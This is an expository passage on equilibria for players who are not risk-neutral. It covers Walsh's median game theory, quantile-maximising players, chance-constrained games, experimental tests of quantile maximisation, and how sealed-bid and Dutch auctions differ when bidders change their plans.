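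*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) extends the analysis to graph games in which players move simultaneously and the token is certain to reach a final point eventually. The question about ranges of values is still NP-complete for players with extreme attitudes to risk. For risk-neutral players it is still undecidable, but an approximate version is decidable in exponential time. The algorithm must return yes if a suitable equilibrium exists, and no if none exists even after every requirement is relaxed by a small amount ε. In other cases it may return either answer. The approximation works because the game is very unlikely to last beyond a certain number of moves, so the players' plans after that point hardly affect their payoffs.

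Extreme attitudes to risk suit some players well. Brice and colleagues suggest, as examples, a safety-critical system that cannot accept any chance of failure and a hacker who can keep trying until an attack succeeds. Extreme pessimism is much less convincing as a description of ordinary caution, because an extreme pessimist would take a sure dollar over a gamble that pays a million dollars but has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying nothing.

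## Players who maximise a median or another quantile

A player who maximises a quantile judges a lottery by a single payoff, as an extreme pessimist does, but usually by a less extreme one than the worst. Such a player never loses by tossing a coin between two equally good actions, so the problem that removed the penny game's equilibrium under a variance penalty does not arise. However, a tiny change in the opponent's probabilities can move a median from one payoff to another, which can also leave a game without an equilibrium.

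### Walsh's median game theory

The statistician John Walsh developed an early theory of games for players who maximise a median. In *Discrete Two-Person Game Theory with Median Payoff Criterion*, Walsh (1969) assumes that each player wants the largest payoff they can reach or exceed with probability at least 1/2, whatever the opponent does. The player finds this payoff as follows.

1. Mark the best payoff in the player's own table, then the next best, and so on down.
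2. After each step, write 1 in the marked cells and 0 in the others, and solve the result as a zero-sum game between risk-neutral players.
3. Stop when the value of that game reaches 1/2. The last payoff marked is the one the player can secure, and an optimal strategy in the game of ones and zeros secures it.

The method works because the average payoff in a table of ones and zeros is the probability of landing on a one. The value of the game is therefore the highest probability of a marked payoff that the player can guarantee.

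In the penny game, Row first marks the 2 at (Top, Left). Column can avoid that cell by playing Right, so the value is 0. Row then marks the 1 at (Bottom, Right), which gives this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

The value is now 1/2, and Row secures it by playing Top and Bottom half the time each, so Row wins at least 1 with probability 1/2. Column's best result is to pay nothing, which happens in the other two cells. Marking these cells also gives a value of 1/2, so Column can pay nothing with probability 1/2 by mixing evenly.

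Row can secure a median of 1 while Column secures a median of 0, even though Column pays whatever Row wins. If both mix evenly, Column pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Half the probability lies at 0 and half at 1 or more, so every number from 0 to 1 is a median of the payment. Row uses the largest of these medians and Column uses the smallest.

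Suppose that the prize at (Top, Left) is 1,000 instead of 2. Players who maximise the median rank the cells in the same order as before, so both still mix evenly, and Column pays 1,000 in a quarter of all rounds. If the players were risk-neutral, Row would play Top and Column would play Left, each with probability 1/1,001. In 99.8% of rounds, Column would then pay 1, and it would pay 1,000 about once in a million rounds.

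Walsh saw this insensitivity as an advantage, because players often know only how their payoffs rank. His method needs the order of the payoffs and the values of at most four of them. It also works when the two players' payoffs are in units that cannot be added or subtracted.

The calculation is also usually easy. If two rows together have a mark in every column, playing each of them half the time hits a mark with probability at least 1/2, whichever column the opponent plays. Sometimes a player can reach 1/2 with fewer marks, so Walsh has the player remove the latest marks one at a time and check whether 1/2 is still achievable.

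In games that are not zero-sum, Walsh distinguished a protective player, who secures a high payoff for themselves, from a vindictive one, who holds the opponent to a low payoff. One strategy does both in the penny game, but Walsh (1970), in *Generally Applicable Solutions for Two-Person Median Game Theory*, concedes that in the "overwhelmingly large class" of games at least one player has no such strategy. He proposes that each player rank pairs of payoffs by desirability and then apply the marking method to that ranking. The solution then depends on how much a player cares about hurting the other, which the payoff tables do not show.

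Walsh and Kelleher (1971), in *Identification of Two-Player Situations Where Cooperation Is Preferable*, let each player choose how sure to be of a result. If the two required probabilities add up to more than 1, both players can do at least as well by agreeing on an outcome as they could alone. Each player can secure a set of acceptable outcomes with the required probability, and the two sets must overlap because their probabilities add up to more than 1. Suppose both players of the penny game want to be 60% sure. Row can then secure only 0, while Column can make sure of paying at most 1 by playing Right. If they agree on (Bottom, Right), Row wins 1 for certain and Column still pays at most 1.

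### Equilibria with a lower or an upper median

Walsh's strategies provide a guarantee against every opponent, but they need not be best replies to each other. If Row knew that Column was tossing a fair coin, Row could play Top and win 2 with probability 1/2. By Walsh's criterion, that is better than winning at least 1 with probability 1/2.

A lottery can have several medians, so we need to say which one a player uses before we can find Nash equilibria. The lower median is the smallest payoff x such that the probability of getting x or less is at least 1/2, as in the earlier definition. The upper median is the largest payoff x such that the probability of getting x or more is at least 1/2.

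The quantile rule is both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, whether it uses the lower or the upper quantile, so the best replies form a convex set. To prove this for the lower quantile, take two lotteries whose τ-quantiles are a and b, with a no larger than b. For any payoff below a, each lottery gives that payoff or less with probability below τ, and so does any mixture of them. Each lottery gives b or less with probability at least τ, and so does any mixture. The mixture's quantile therefore lies between a and b. *Statistical Games* (2024) calls this the intermediacy lemma and proves it for quantiles that are not unique.

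Let Row play Top with probability p and Column play Left with probability q. Column pays nothing with probability z = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and a little algebra gives

1 − 2z = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q).

Column is therefore more likely than not to pay something when p and q are on the same side of one-half, and more likely than not to pay nothing when they are on opposite sides.

If both players maximise the lower median, the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. Row's median is above 0 only if p and q are on the same side of 1/2, and Column's is 0 only if they are on opposite sides. If q is not 1/2, Row picks a p on the same side, and Column then wants to switch sides. If q is 1/2 but p is not, Column wants to move to the side opposite p. If both are 1/2, Row's median is 0 and Column's is −1, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

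With the upper median, an even mixture by both players is no longer an equilibrium, because Row would switch to Top. But any pair of strategies in which Row mixes evenly and Column plays Left with probability below one-half is an equilibrium. Column then pays nothing with probability exactly 1/2, which counts as a median of 0, the best possible result for Column. Row wins at least 1 with probability 1/2 and cannot reach a median of 2, because Column plays Left too rarely. There are two other equilibria, one in which Row plays Top for certain and Column mixes evenly, and one in which Row mixes evenly and Column plays Left for certain.

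| Median that both players use | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | Row's median | Column's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Upper | 1/2 | Anything below 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last two rows, Column pays 2 or nothing with equal probability. Row values this as winning 2, while Column values it as paying nothing. The two medians do not sum to zero because reversing the sign of a lottery's payoffs turns its lower median into its upper one. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, note that neither the lower-median nor the upper-median convention is symmetric under this reversal.

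The choice of convention rarely matters for a single decision, since it affects only lotteries where the probability of getting some payoff or less is exactly one-half. It matters a great deal in the penny game, because every equilibrium involves such a lottery. Without one, at least one player has a reason to change strategy.

If both players instead maximise their 5% quantile, equilibria no longer depend on ties, but there are still too many of them to give a useful prediction. Row can be 95% sure of winning something only if Column is almost certain to play one particular column. If p and q are both between 0.05 and 0.95 and their product is below 0.05, Row's 5% quantile is 0 and Column's is −1, and neither player can improve on this. For example, Row might play Top 20% of the time and Column play Left 20% of the time, or Row might play Top 50% of the time and Column play Left 8% of the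 time.

### A game with no median equilibrium

The penny game has an equilibrium under both conventions, but the quantile rule does not guarantee one in every game. If Column plays Left with probability 0.4, Row's best replies under the lower median are all values of p below one-half, but not one-half itself. This set is convex but lacks an endpoint, so continuity fails and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

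This gap can leave a game without any equilibrium. Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay all maximise the lower median in the following game.

- Dora can play Safe and get 1. If she plays Risky, she gets 2 when Emil plays Left and nothing when he plays Right.
- Fay bets "yes" or "no" on whether Dora will get 2. She wins 1 if she is correct, and otherwise nothing.
- Emil wins 1 if he plays Left and Fay bets "no", or if he plays Right and Fay bets "yes". Otherwise he gets nothing.

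Let e be the probability that Dora gets 2. If e is above one-half, Fay bets "yes" more than half the time, so Emil plays Right more than half the time. But e would then be below one-half.

If e is below one-half, Fay mostly bets "no" and Emil mostly plays Left. Dora could then raise her median to 2 by always playing Risky, so she is not playing a best reply.

The remaining case is that e is exactly one-half. If Emil plays Left more than half the time, Dora sometimes plays Safe and could raise her median to 2 by playing Risky more often. If he plays Left exactly half the time, Dora must be playing Risky for certain. Her lower median is then 0, and Safe would give her 1. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

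Equilibrium in beliefs helped with the variance penalty but does not help here, because any mixture of a quantile-maximiser's best replies is also a best reply.

However, the example is sensitive to the players' decision rules. If all three players use the upper median, the game has an equilibrium in which Dora plays Risky, Emil tosses a fair coin and Fay bets either way. The game also has an equilibrium if all three maximise the same τ-quantile for any other τ above 0. It has none at τ = 0, where only the worst payoff counts.

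Every finite game has at least a weaker form of equilibrium, in which no player would deviate if they valued their current strategy at its upper quantile and every alternative at its lower quantile. To show this, suppose we add a small, normally distributed disturbance to every payoff. Each quantile strictly between 0 and 1 is then unique and varies continuously with the strategies, so Nash's argument gives an equilibrium. As the disturbance shrinks towards zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches a limit, and that limit is an equilibrium in the weaker sense. In Dora's game, one such limit has Dora playing Risky and Emil tossing a fair coin.

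Other rules with jumps can remove an equilibrium even when they satisfy independence. One is the tail order, which compares the probabilities of the highest payoff first, and those of the next highest only if there is a tie. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021) constructs a two-player game in which this order leaves no equilibrium. The penny game is another example. If Column plays Left with any positive probability, Row plays Top for certain to get the best chance of 2, and Column then switches to Right. If Column never plays Left, Row plays Bottom for certain, and Column switches to Left. The tail order satisfies the expected utility axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates only continuity.

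*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) likewise finds no general guarantee of an equilibrium for a class of rules whose values add up across independent gambles. Medians don't add up in this way. A 40% chance of 1 has a median of 0, but the sum of two such independent gambles has a median of 1.

### Taking the quantile after averaging

Engineers and operations researchers have studied games in which players maximise a quantile and the payoff in each cell of the table is itself random. A wind farm's profit, for example, depends on the weather as well as on its rivals' bids. An equilibrium is much easier to guarantee in these games.

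*Existence of Nash equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games* (Singh, Jouini and Lisser, 2015) first averages each player's payoff over everyone's mixed strategies. This average is still random because payoffs also depend on the weather. Each player then maximises the highest level that the average reaches with a chosen probability α, such as 95%.

If the payoffs are independent and normally distributed, the average is normal too, and the player's value is

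mean + (standard deviation) × k,

where k is the (1 − α)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, or −1.645 for α = 0.95. The standard deviation of the average is a convex function of the player's own probabilities. For α of at least one-half, k is not positive, so the value is concave. It is also continuous, and an equilibrium therefore exists. Singh and colleagues extend the result to a wider family of bell-shaped distributions. If only one of each player's actions has random payoffs, and these are normal and independent, an equilibrium exists for every α.

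Suppose a player has two actions with independent normal payoffs, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At the 95% level, either action alone is worth 1 − 1.645 = −0.645. An even mixture has a standard deviation of 0.707, so it is worth 1 − 1.645 × 0.707 = −0.163. The player prefers to mix because mixing in this model averages the two payoffs, like dividing money between two investments.

That makes sense for a company that can divide its output between two markets, but not for someone who tosses a coin and then takes one action, because the toss does not reduce the risk of either action. The payoff after the toss is still normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its 5% quantile is still −0.645. In the penny game, the payments are fixed, so averaging leaves nothing random and these players behave exactly like risk-neutral ones.

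*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) uses the same order of operations with other measures of risk. Each player has several samples of the payoff table, averages over the mixed strategies within each sample, and then applies a measure such as the semideviation or expected shortfall across the samples. These measures are coherent, so, among other things, combining two risks never counts as worse than bearing them separately. As a result, the player's value is concave in the player's own probabilities and an equilibrium exists. Nash's proof did not apply in the earlier discussion of expected shortfall because the measure there also covered the player's own random choice of action.

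In one of Gangwani and Sinha's examples, there are two equally likely samples, and a player gets 1 for matching the opponent in the first and for mismatching in the second. Suppose the opponent plays a pure strategy and the player subtracts the full semideviation from the mean. Either action is worth 0.25, but an even mixture is worth 0.5 because it averages 0.5 in both samples. As with the normal payoffs, the gain comes from averaging over the player's mixture before measuring the risk. Gangwani and Sinha also show that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for several common risk measures, which puts it in the same class of hard problems as finding one for risk-neutral players.

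A quantile is not a coherent risk measure, because diversifying can increase the measured risk. Suppose a bank has two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% quantile of the loss is 0 for each loan alone. But at least one loan fails with probability 7.84%, so the 95% quantile of the combined loss is 100. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) mentions this well-known drawback but adds that quantiles still play a central role in finance.

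Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, propose a rule for players who play a game only once. Each player chooses the action most likely to give at least as much as every other available action. Any mixture of such actions counts as a best reply by definition, so the set of best replies is convex. The probability that an action does at least as well as the others varies continuously with the opponents' strategies, so every finite game has an equilibrium.

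In the penny game, Top does better than Bottom exactly when Column plays Left, so Row is willing to mix when Left has probability one-half. Column is willing to mix when Top has probability one-half. In equilibrium, the players therefore use Walsh's strategies, and this does not change if the larger prize rises to 1,000.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues motivate their rule with a small firm that could go bankrupt if it entered the smartphone market and failed. But the rule ignores the size of losses, so "risk-averse" is a misleading name for it. If entering gave a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 1,000, and staying out gave 0, the firm would enter.

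### What the axioms say for quantiles

The main theoretical argument for quantiles is that they depend only on the order of the payoffs. If we square every payoff in a lottery of non-negative payoffs, its median is squared too, but its mean isn't necessarily. For example, an even chance of 0 or 2 has a mean of 1, and squaring the payoffs raises the mean to 2, although 1 squared is still 1.

Chambers (2009) proved in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* that quantiles are the only rules that have this property, never value a lottery above one that stochastically dominates it, and satisfy a weak form of continuity. Fadina and colleagues showed that the first property alone is enough if it holds for every continuous transformation that never reverses the order of two payoffs, including those that make some payoffs equal.

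Suppose a rule valued an even chance of 0 or 2 at 1. If we relabelled payoffs so that 0 and 2 stayed the same but 1 became 1.5, the lottery would not change, yet the rule would have to value it at 1.5. The value must therefore be one of the payoffs in the lottery. The rest of the proof, which is harder, shows that the rule picks the same quantile in every lottery.

Charles Manski first studied quantile-maximisers' attitudes to risk in 1988. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gave axioms for people who have to form their own probabilities. Under her central axiom, every option has a pivotal event. Changing the outcomes outside that event doesn't affect the person's choice, provided that the better outcomes stay at least as good as the pivotal event's outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it. In this theory τ itself measures the person's attitude to risk,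 from extreme caution at 0, where only the worst outcome counts, to extreme boldness at 1.

Rostek's case for quantile maximisation is strongest when outcomes can be ranked but have no natural numerical values, as with school grades, careers or online ratings. An expected utility maximiser must assign a number to each outcome, and the choice may depend on which numbers they pick. Quantiles are also statistically robust, because a few extreme results hardly affect them, and they exist even for distributions with no mean.

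Robustness is useful in an estimate, but not obviously in a decision. A statistician may ignore an extreme observation because it is probably an error, but a player who ignores an extreme payoff may still receive it. Walsh thought the median especially suitable when there is little interest in the tails of the distribution, and accepted that the mean can be better when rare, extreme results matter. Rostek warns against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters, since a quantile-maximiser has no preference for diversification.

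Walsh suggested that players avoid a "catastrophe" by deleting any row or column that contains one before applying the median method. In the penny game with a prize of 1,000, Column would delete Left and always play Right. Row could then play Bottom and win 1 every time. This is close to the risk-neutral equilibrium, in which Column plays Right with probability 1,000/1,001. But Column has to use the size of the payoffs to decide that 1,000 is a catastrophe and 2 is not, and Walsh's method was supposed to make that unnecessary.

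Banks have the same problem with value-at-risk, which is a low quantile of their returns, typically 1% or 5%. A low quantile ignores how bad the worst cases are, even though it sounds cautious. In the game with a prize of 1,000, a Column who maximises the 5% quantile accepts any chance below 5% of having to pay the prize, and would do the same if the prize were a million. Regulators have proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, but Fadina and colleagues note that banks and insurers still use value-at-risk widely.

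The quantile rule also fails to explain the Allais choices, although it violates independence. In the first choice, only players with τ of 0.01 or less strictly prefer the certain million. Players with τ between 0.01 and 0.90 are indifferent, because both options have a τ-quantile of 1 million. In the second choice, only players with τ above 0.90 strictly prefer the riskier option, so no single τ gives both preferences.

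### Do people maximise quantiles?

De Castro, Galvao and colleagues ran the first experiment to measure how common such players are. In *Do people maximize quantiles?* (2022), they concluded that a quantile rule outperforms expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on how one counts. Their 2020 working paper of the same title gives a range of 30% to 50% and describes the design and results in detail.

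The participants were 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each made 121 choices between option A, which paid $6 or $10, and option B, which paid $2 or $16. The probability of the lower prize in each option varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the choices covered every combination. Each student made another 121 choices with the $16 prize raised to $24. A quantile-maximiser would choose the same way both times, because the prizes still rank in the same order. At the end, the computer paid each student for one decision drawn at random from the whole session.

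De Castro and colleagues fitted two models to each student's 242 choices. One assumed that the student maximised an unknown quantile τ, and the other that the student maximised expected utility, with utility equal to an unknown power of the money. They counted how many choices each model predicted correctly. With the standard cut-off, the quantile model did better for 19 students and expected utility for 40, with two ties. Other cut-offs put 21 or 25 students in the quantile group. The average estimate of τ was 0.42, so on average the students were slightly more cautious than a median-maximiser.

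These counts make the two groups look more distinct than they are. On average, expected utility correctly predicted only 0.9 percentage points more choices, a difference that was not statistically significant, so many students were classified by a few choices. The comparison also allowed only one family of utility functions, and de Castro and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible family might have fitted better.

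The quantile model gets some support from the fact that the average estimate of τ hardly changed when the larger prize rose from $16 to $24. The estimated exponent on money, by contrast, fell from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men, so expected utility fits the choices only if the students became more risk-averse when a single prize changed. However, they also chose option B somewhat more often, which strict quantile-maximisers would not have done.

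In the second part of the experiment, students chose one of six rules for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three rules maximised the average of the earnings, their square root or their square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Each student chose a rule eight times, for different sets of prizes. The most popular rules were the average of the earnings and the median (the 50% rule).

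| Times out of eight that a student chose the same kind of rule | Quantile | Expected utility | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19 | 29 | 13 |
| At least 7 | 10 | 12 | 39 |

The first row is weak evidence because half of the rules on the menu were quantile rules. If all 61 students had picked rules at random, about 22 would have chosen quantile rules at least five times, more than the 19 who did. The second row is stronger evidence because random picking would have put only about two students in each of the first two groups. The ten who kept choosing quantile rules probably did so deliberately.

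De Castro, Galvao, Kim and colleagues also compared quantile maximisation with mean-variance preferences in a portfolio experiment. The mean-variance model did better when they grouped the results by person, and the quantile model when they grouped them by task. They concluded that the mean-variance model predicts choices better when people find it hard to see how the lotteries differ, and the quantile model when the differences are clear. In both experiments chance alone decided the payoffs, so neither shows whether people use medians against an opponent.

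## Sealed bids and falling-price auctions

Auctions are games that economists have often run for real money. In a sealed first-price auction, each bidder writes down one price, and the highest bidder wins and pays that price. In a Dutch auction, a clock starts at a high price and counts down until a bidder stops it and buys at the price showing. Bidders who maximise expected utility have no reason to bid differently in the two auctions. Bidders who penalise variance or have Allais-type preferences may plan to stop the clock at one price but prefer a different price once the clock reaches it, so the two auctions can have different equilibria.

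### Why the two auctions look like one game

William Vickrey argued in 1961 that the two auctions are strategically the same. While the clock runs, a Dutch bidder learns only that nobody has stopped it yet, and once somebody does, it is too late to respond. The bidder's strategy is therefore a single number, the price at which to stop. If the bidders instead submitted these numbers in sealed envelopes, the same person would win at the same price.

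However, a bidder in a Dutch auction can change their planned stopping price as the price falls. Their chance of winning at any given lower price also rises, because any rival who planned to stop the clock above the current price would already have done so.

Suppose a bidder values the object at 10 and is choosing between two prices, 6 and 4. There is a 50% chance that the clock reaches 6 with the object unsold. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it goes on to reach 4 unsold. Buying at 6 is a gain of 4, and buying at 4 is a gain of 6. Before the auction, an expected utility maximiser compares

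0.5u(4) + 0.5u(0) with 0.4u(6) + 0.6u(0).

If we subtract 0.5u(0) from both sides and double the result, we get a comparison of u(4) with 0.8u(6) + 0.2u(0). The bidder makes the same comparison when the clock shows 6, so the 50% doesn't affect the choice. This holds for any utility function. A risk-neutral bidder chooses 4 in both auctions, and a bidder with square-root utility chooses 6 in both.

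### A bidder who changes her mind

Now suppose the bidder penalises variance, with λ = 0.1. When the clock shows 6, she can take a certain gain of 4. If she waits, her gain has a mean of 4.8 and a variance of 5.76. Waiting is therefore worth 4.8 − 0.1 × 5.76 = 4.224 to her, so she waits.

Before the auction, a plan to claim at 6 gives her a gain of 4 with probability 0.5. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4, so the plan is worth 1.6. A plan to wait for 4 gives her a gain of 6 with probability 0.4. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 8.64, so that plan is worth 1.536. She therefore bids 6 in a sealed auction.

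| | Claim at 6 | Wait for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the auction** | 1.600 | 1.536 |
| **When the clock shows 6** | 4.000 | 4.224 |

We can see why she changes her mind by writing her rule as the mean, minus λ times the average square, plus λ times the square of the mean. When the chance of reaching 6 rises from 50% to 100%, the first two terms double for both options, but the last one quadruples. Waiting has the higher mean, so it gains more from the last term. She switches to waiting once the chance of reaching 6 unsold passes 68%, which happens while the clock is still above 6.

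The gain of 6 exceeds 1/(2λ) = 5, the limit within which the penalty never favours a dominated lottery, but the same reversal also occurs within that limit. With prices of 6.5 and 5 and the same probabilities, claiming beats waiting by 1.444 to 1.400 beforehand, and waiting beats claiming by 3.6 to 3.5 at the clock. The exponential utility that the penalty approximates, with coefficient 0.2, produces no reversal. At the original prices, a bidder with that utility waits for 4 in both auctions.

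A bidder who maximises the upper median also reverses their preference. Before the auction, they prefer claiming at 6, which has an upper median payoff of 4, to waiting, which has one of 0. Once the price falls to 6, they prefer to wait, because waiting then has a median payoff of 6.

Karni (1988), in *On the equivalence between descending bid auctions and first price sealed bid*, proved that bidders bid the same price in both auctions if and only if they maximise expected utility. He concluded that the two auctions are different games, because the same strategies can lead to different payoffs.

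If the object has a known value, a few other rules also produce equal bids. One example is Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. For a bidder who follows it, claiming at 6 is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.96 when judged beforehand, and the values are 4 and 3.84 at the clock, so the 50% cancels here too. This bidder values a single prize g with probability p at p²g, the square of p√g, and so ranks such lotteries exactly as someone with square-root utility would. The bidder's violation of independence would show only if the object itself were risky.

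### Keeping the plan or planning around the change

The variance-penalising bidder's behaviour in a Dutch auction depends on how she treats her earlier plan. If she can commit to it, for example by instructing an agent to stop the clock at 6, the Dutch auction is equivalent to the sealed auction. An equilibrium in committed plans is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone chooses a stopping price at the start.

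She might also keep to 6 without any commitment if she follows Machina's view that past risks still count. When the clock shows 6, she would then still compare 1.6 with 1.536.

In consistent planning, the bidder instead treats her later self as another player. She predicts what that self will do, given its preferences at the time, and chooses the best plan that it will carry out. Robert Strotz suggested this in the 1950s for people whose spending plans change over time. In the example, the bidder knows that she will wait when the clock shows 6, so she cannot plan to claim at 6.

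If she instead works backwards, like the players Dekel and colleagues describe, she treats reaching a price of 6 as equivalent to a certain 4.224 if she then waits and a certain 4 if she claims. A half chance of 4.224 is worth 1.666 to her and a half chance of 4 is worth 1.6, so she plans from the start to wait. If she evaluates a sealed bid in the same two stages, she also bids 4.

| How the bidder treats her plan | Sealed bid | Price she holds out for at the clock |
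|---|---|---|
| Commits to it | 6 | 6 |
| Still counts past risks | 6 | 6 |
| Plans consistently | 6 | 4 |
| Works backwards in both auctions | 4 | 4 |

Only consistent planning makes the sealed-bid and falling-price auctions differ, but it requires the fewest special assumptions about how the bidder makes each choice. Under consistent planning, she cannot commit in advance, ignores past risks, and multiplies probabilities.

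### An investor with two bets

Investors who penalise variance have the same problem when they can adjust their holdings over time. Suppose an investor with λ = 0.1 can bet twice. Each unit staked gains 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, so the payoff per unit has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. Staking *a* in one bet is worth *a* − 0.4*a*², which is highest at *a* = 1.25.

The investor's best plan for both bets together is to stake 1.56 on the first, then 0.63 after a win or 1.88 after a loss. Staking less after a win and more after a loss narrows the spread of the final total. But after the first bet, an investor who considers only what can still happen no longer cares about that spread, and wants to stake 1.25 after either result.

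| Investor | First stake | Stake after a win | Stake after a loss | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the best plan | 1.56 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 1.406 |
| Plans consistently | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.250 |
| Expects to keep the plan but does not | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.211 |

The consistent planner does better than the investor who wrongly expects to keep the plan, but would still pay up to 0.156 for a way to commit. The main objection to consistent planning as a standard of rationality is that the two selves' choices together lead to a worse result than commitment would, by the investor's own ranking at the start. The defence is that no better plan is feasible if the later self is free to choose.

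### Auctions as games between selves

Karni and Safra (1988), in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, built consistent planning into the definition of equilibrium. They studied an auction in which the price rises and bidders drop out until one is left. They treated each bidder as a team of players, one for every price the auctioneer may announce. Teammates share the same preferences, but each controls only the decision at its own price. In equilibrium, every player chooses a best reply to all the others, including its teammates.

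The object in their auction may be a lottery ticket, whose value to a bidder is the most the bidder would pay to be certain of getting the ticket. They assume that if all the remaining bidders drop out at the same price, nobody gets the object. This is unrealistic, but it simplifies the analysis and hardly matters when ties are very unlikely.

Karni and Safra prove that an equilibrium exists if the bidders' preferences are quasiconcave. If the preferences also satisfy betweenness, it is optimal for each bidder to stay in until the price reaches their value, so the person who values the object most wins. Betweenness means that a bidder who prefers one lottery to another ranks any mixture of the two strictly between them. With strictly quasiconcave preferences, a bidder may randomise between staying and leaving, and someone else may win. The existence theorem does not cover bidders who penalise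 variance, because their preferences are not quasiconcave.

Consistent planning also does not restore the equilibrium of the penny game, because Row still dislikes mixing. Dekel and colleagues found that guaranteeing an equilibrium requires both quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity when players consider only plans they will carry out.

In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an expected utility maximiser should bid the object's value, because that bid wins exactly when the price is worth paying. Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences*, show that bidding this way is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

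For example, a bidder with λ = 1/4 values a toss between 0 and 4 at 1. Suppose her only rival is equally likely to bid 0.9 or far more than 1. If she bids 1, she has a half chance of getting the toss for 0.9. Getting it at that price for certain would be worth 0.1 to her, but the half chance has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of about 2.30, so it is worth −0.026. She would do better to bid less than 0.9 and never win.

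### Bidders with Allais-type preferences

*First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders* (Nakajima, 2011) uses consistent planning to predict which auction raises more money. Its leading example has the same odds as the one above. A bidder prefers a 40% chance of winning at $400 to a 50% chance of winning at $500, but prefers winning at $500 for certain to an 80% chance of winning at $400. In a sealed-bid auction, this bidder bids $400. In a Dutch auction, the bidder stops the clock at $500 because doing so guarantees a win.

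The variance-penalising bidder does the opposite. She bids more in the sealed auction than in the falling-price auction, where she waits for a lower price. She becomes bolder as winning becomes more likely, whereas Nakajima's bidder becomes more cautious, as people do when they take the certain million in the first Allais choice.

To compare equilibria, Nakajima measures caution by how far the price must fall to compensate a bidder for a small proportional drop in the chance of winning. Write φ for this number, q for the chance of winning and g for the gain from winning. Under expected utility, φ does not depend on q. For Allais-type bidders it rises with q. With a variance penalty, it works out as

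φ = g + λg² / (1 − 2λ(1 − q)g),

which falls as q rises, provided that g is below 1/(2λ).

In both auctions, the equilibrium bid rises with the bidder's value at a rate proportional to φ. Sealed bidders weigh a change in their bid at q equal to their overall chance of winning. A Dutch bidder about to stop the clock is certain to win by doing so, so they weigh the change at q = 1. Allais-type bidders therefore bid more in the Dutch auction, and Nakajima proves that its revenue is never lower than the sealed auction's, whatever the bidders' values.

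For bidders who become bolder, the order reverses. Nakajima credits this result to Robert Weber, whose *The Allais Paradox, Dutch Auctions, and Alpha-Utility Theory* (1982) proved it for one class of such preferences. We can check it numerically for the variance penalty. Suppose two bidders have λ = 0.1 and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A bidder with a value of 10 bids 5.75 in the sealed auction but stops the Dutch clock at 5.67. The seller receives 3.74 on average from the sealed auction and 3.68 from the Dutch one, a difference of 1.7%. If the bidders were risk-neutral, both auctions would bring in 3.33 on average.

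Nakajima assumes that bidders foresee their changes of mind, which can make them stop even earlier. Suppose the clock shows $3, and a bidder has a 50% chance of winning by waiting for $2 and a 25% chance by waiting for $1. The bidder would most like to wait for $1, but knows they would give in and stop at $2. If they prefer buying at $3 to a 50% chance of buying at $2, they stop immediately. A naive bidder would wait, expecting to hold out for $1, and then stop at $2.

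The same reasoning applies to a "buy it now" price, at which any bidder can have the object before a sealed auction begins. Nakajima shows that a suitable "buy it now" price increases revenue from Allais-type bidders. If nobody accepts it, the bidders learn that their rivals' values are not very high. They then expect to win, so they become more cautious and bid more. With expected utility maximisers, adding a "buy it now" price typically lowers revenue, because the object may go to somebody who does not value it most.

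### What bidders actually pay

Experiments have found revenue differences in both directions. In laboratory auctions by Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982), Dutch auctions brought in about 3–5% less than sealed-bid ones. But in *Using Field Experiments to Test Equivalence between Auction Formats* (1999), Reiley sold collectible trading cards over the Internet and found that Dutch auctions brought in 30% more.

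In the laboratory the price fell by between 0.75% and 2% of its starting level every second, while in the field it fell by about 5% a day. Katok and Kwasnica (2007), in *Time is money*, tested the effect of speed directly in an experiment at Harvard Business School. Three people at a time bid for an imaginary object, whose value to each was a random number from 1 to 100 tokens. In the Dutch auctions, the price started at 100 tokens and fell by 5 every 1, 10 or 30 seconds. Each version had six groups of six people, who played 21 rounds with changing opponents.

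| Auction | Average price in tokens | Difference from the sealed auction |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 1 second per step | 58.89 | −9% |
| Dutch, 10 seconds per step | 62.92 | −3% |
| Dutch, 30 seconds per step | 66.61 | +3% |
| Sealed | 64.88 | |

The results for the two faster clocks differ significantly from those for the sealed auction (p = 0.002 and 0.041), while the evidence of a difference is weaker for the slowest clock (p = 0.065). All four averages are well above 50, the price that risk-neutral bidders would pay in equilibrium.

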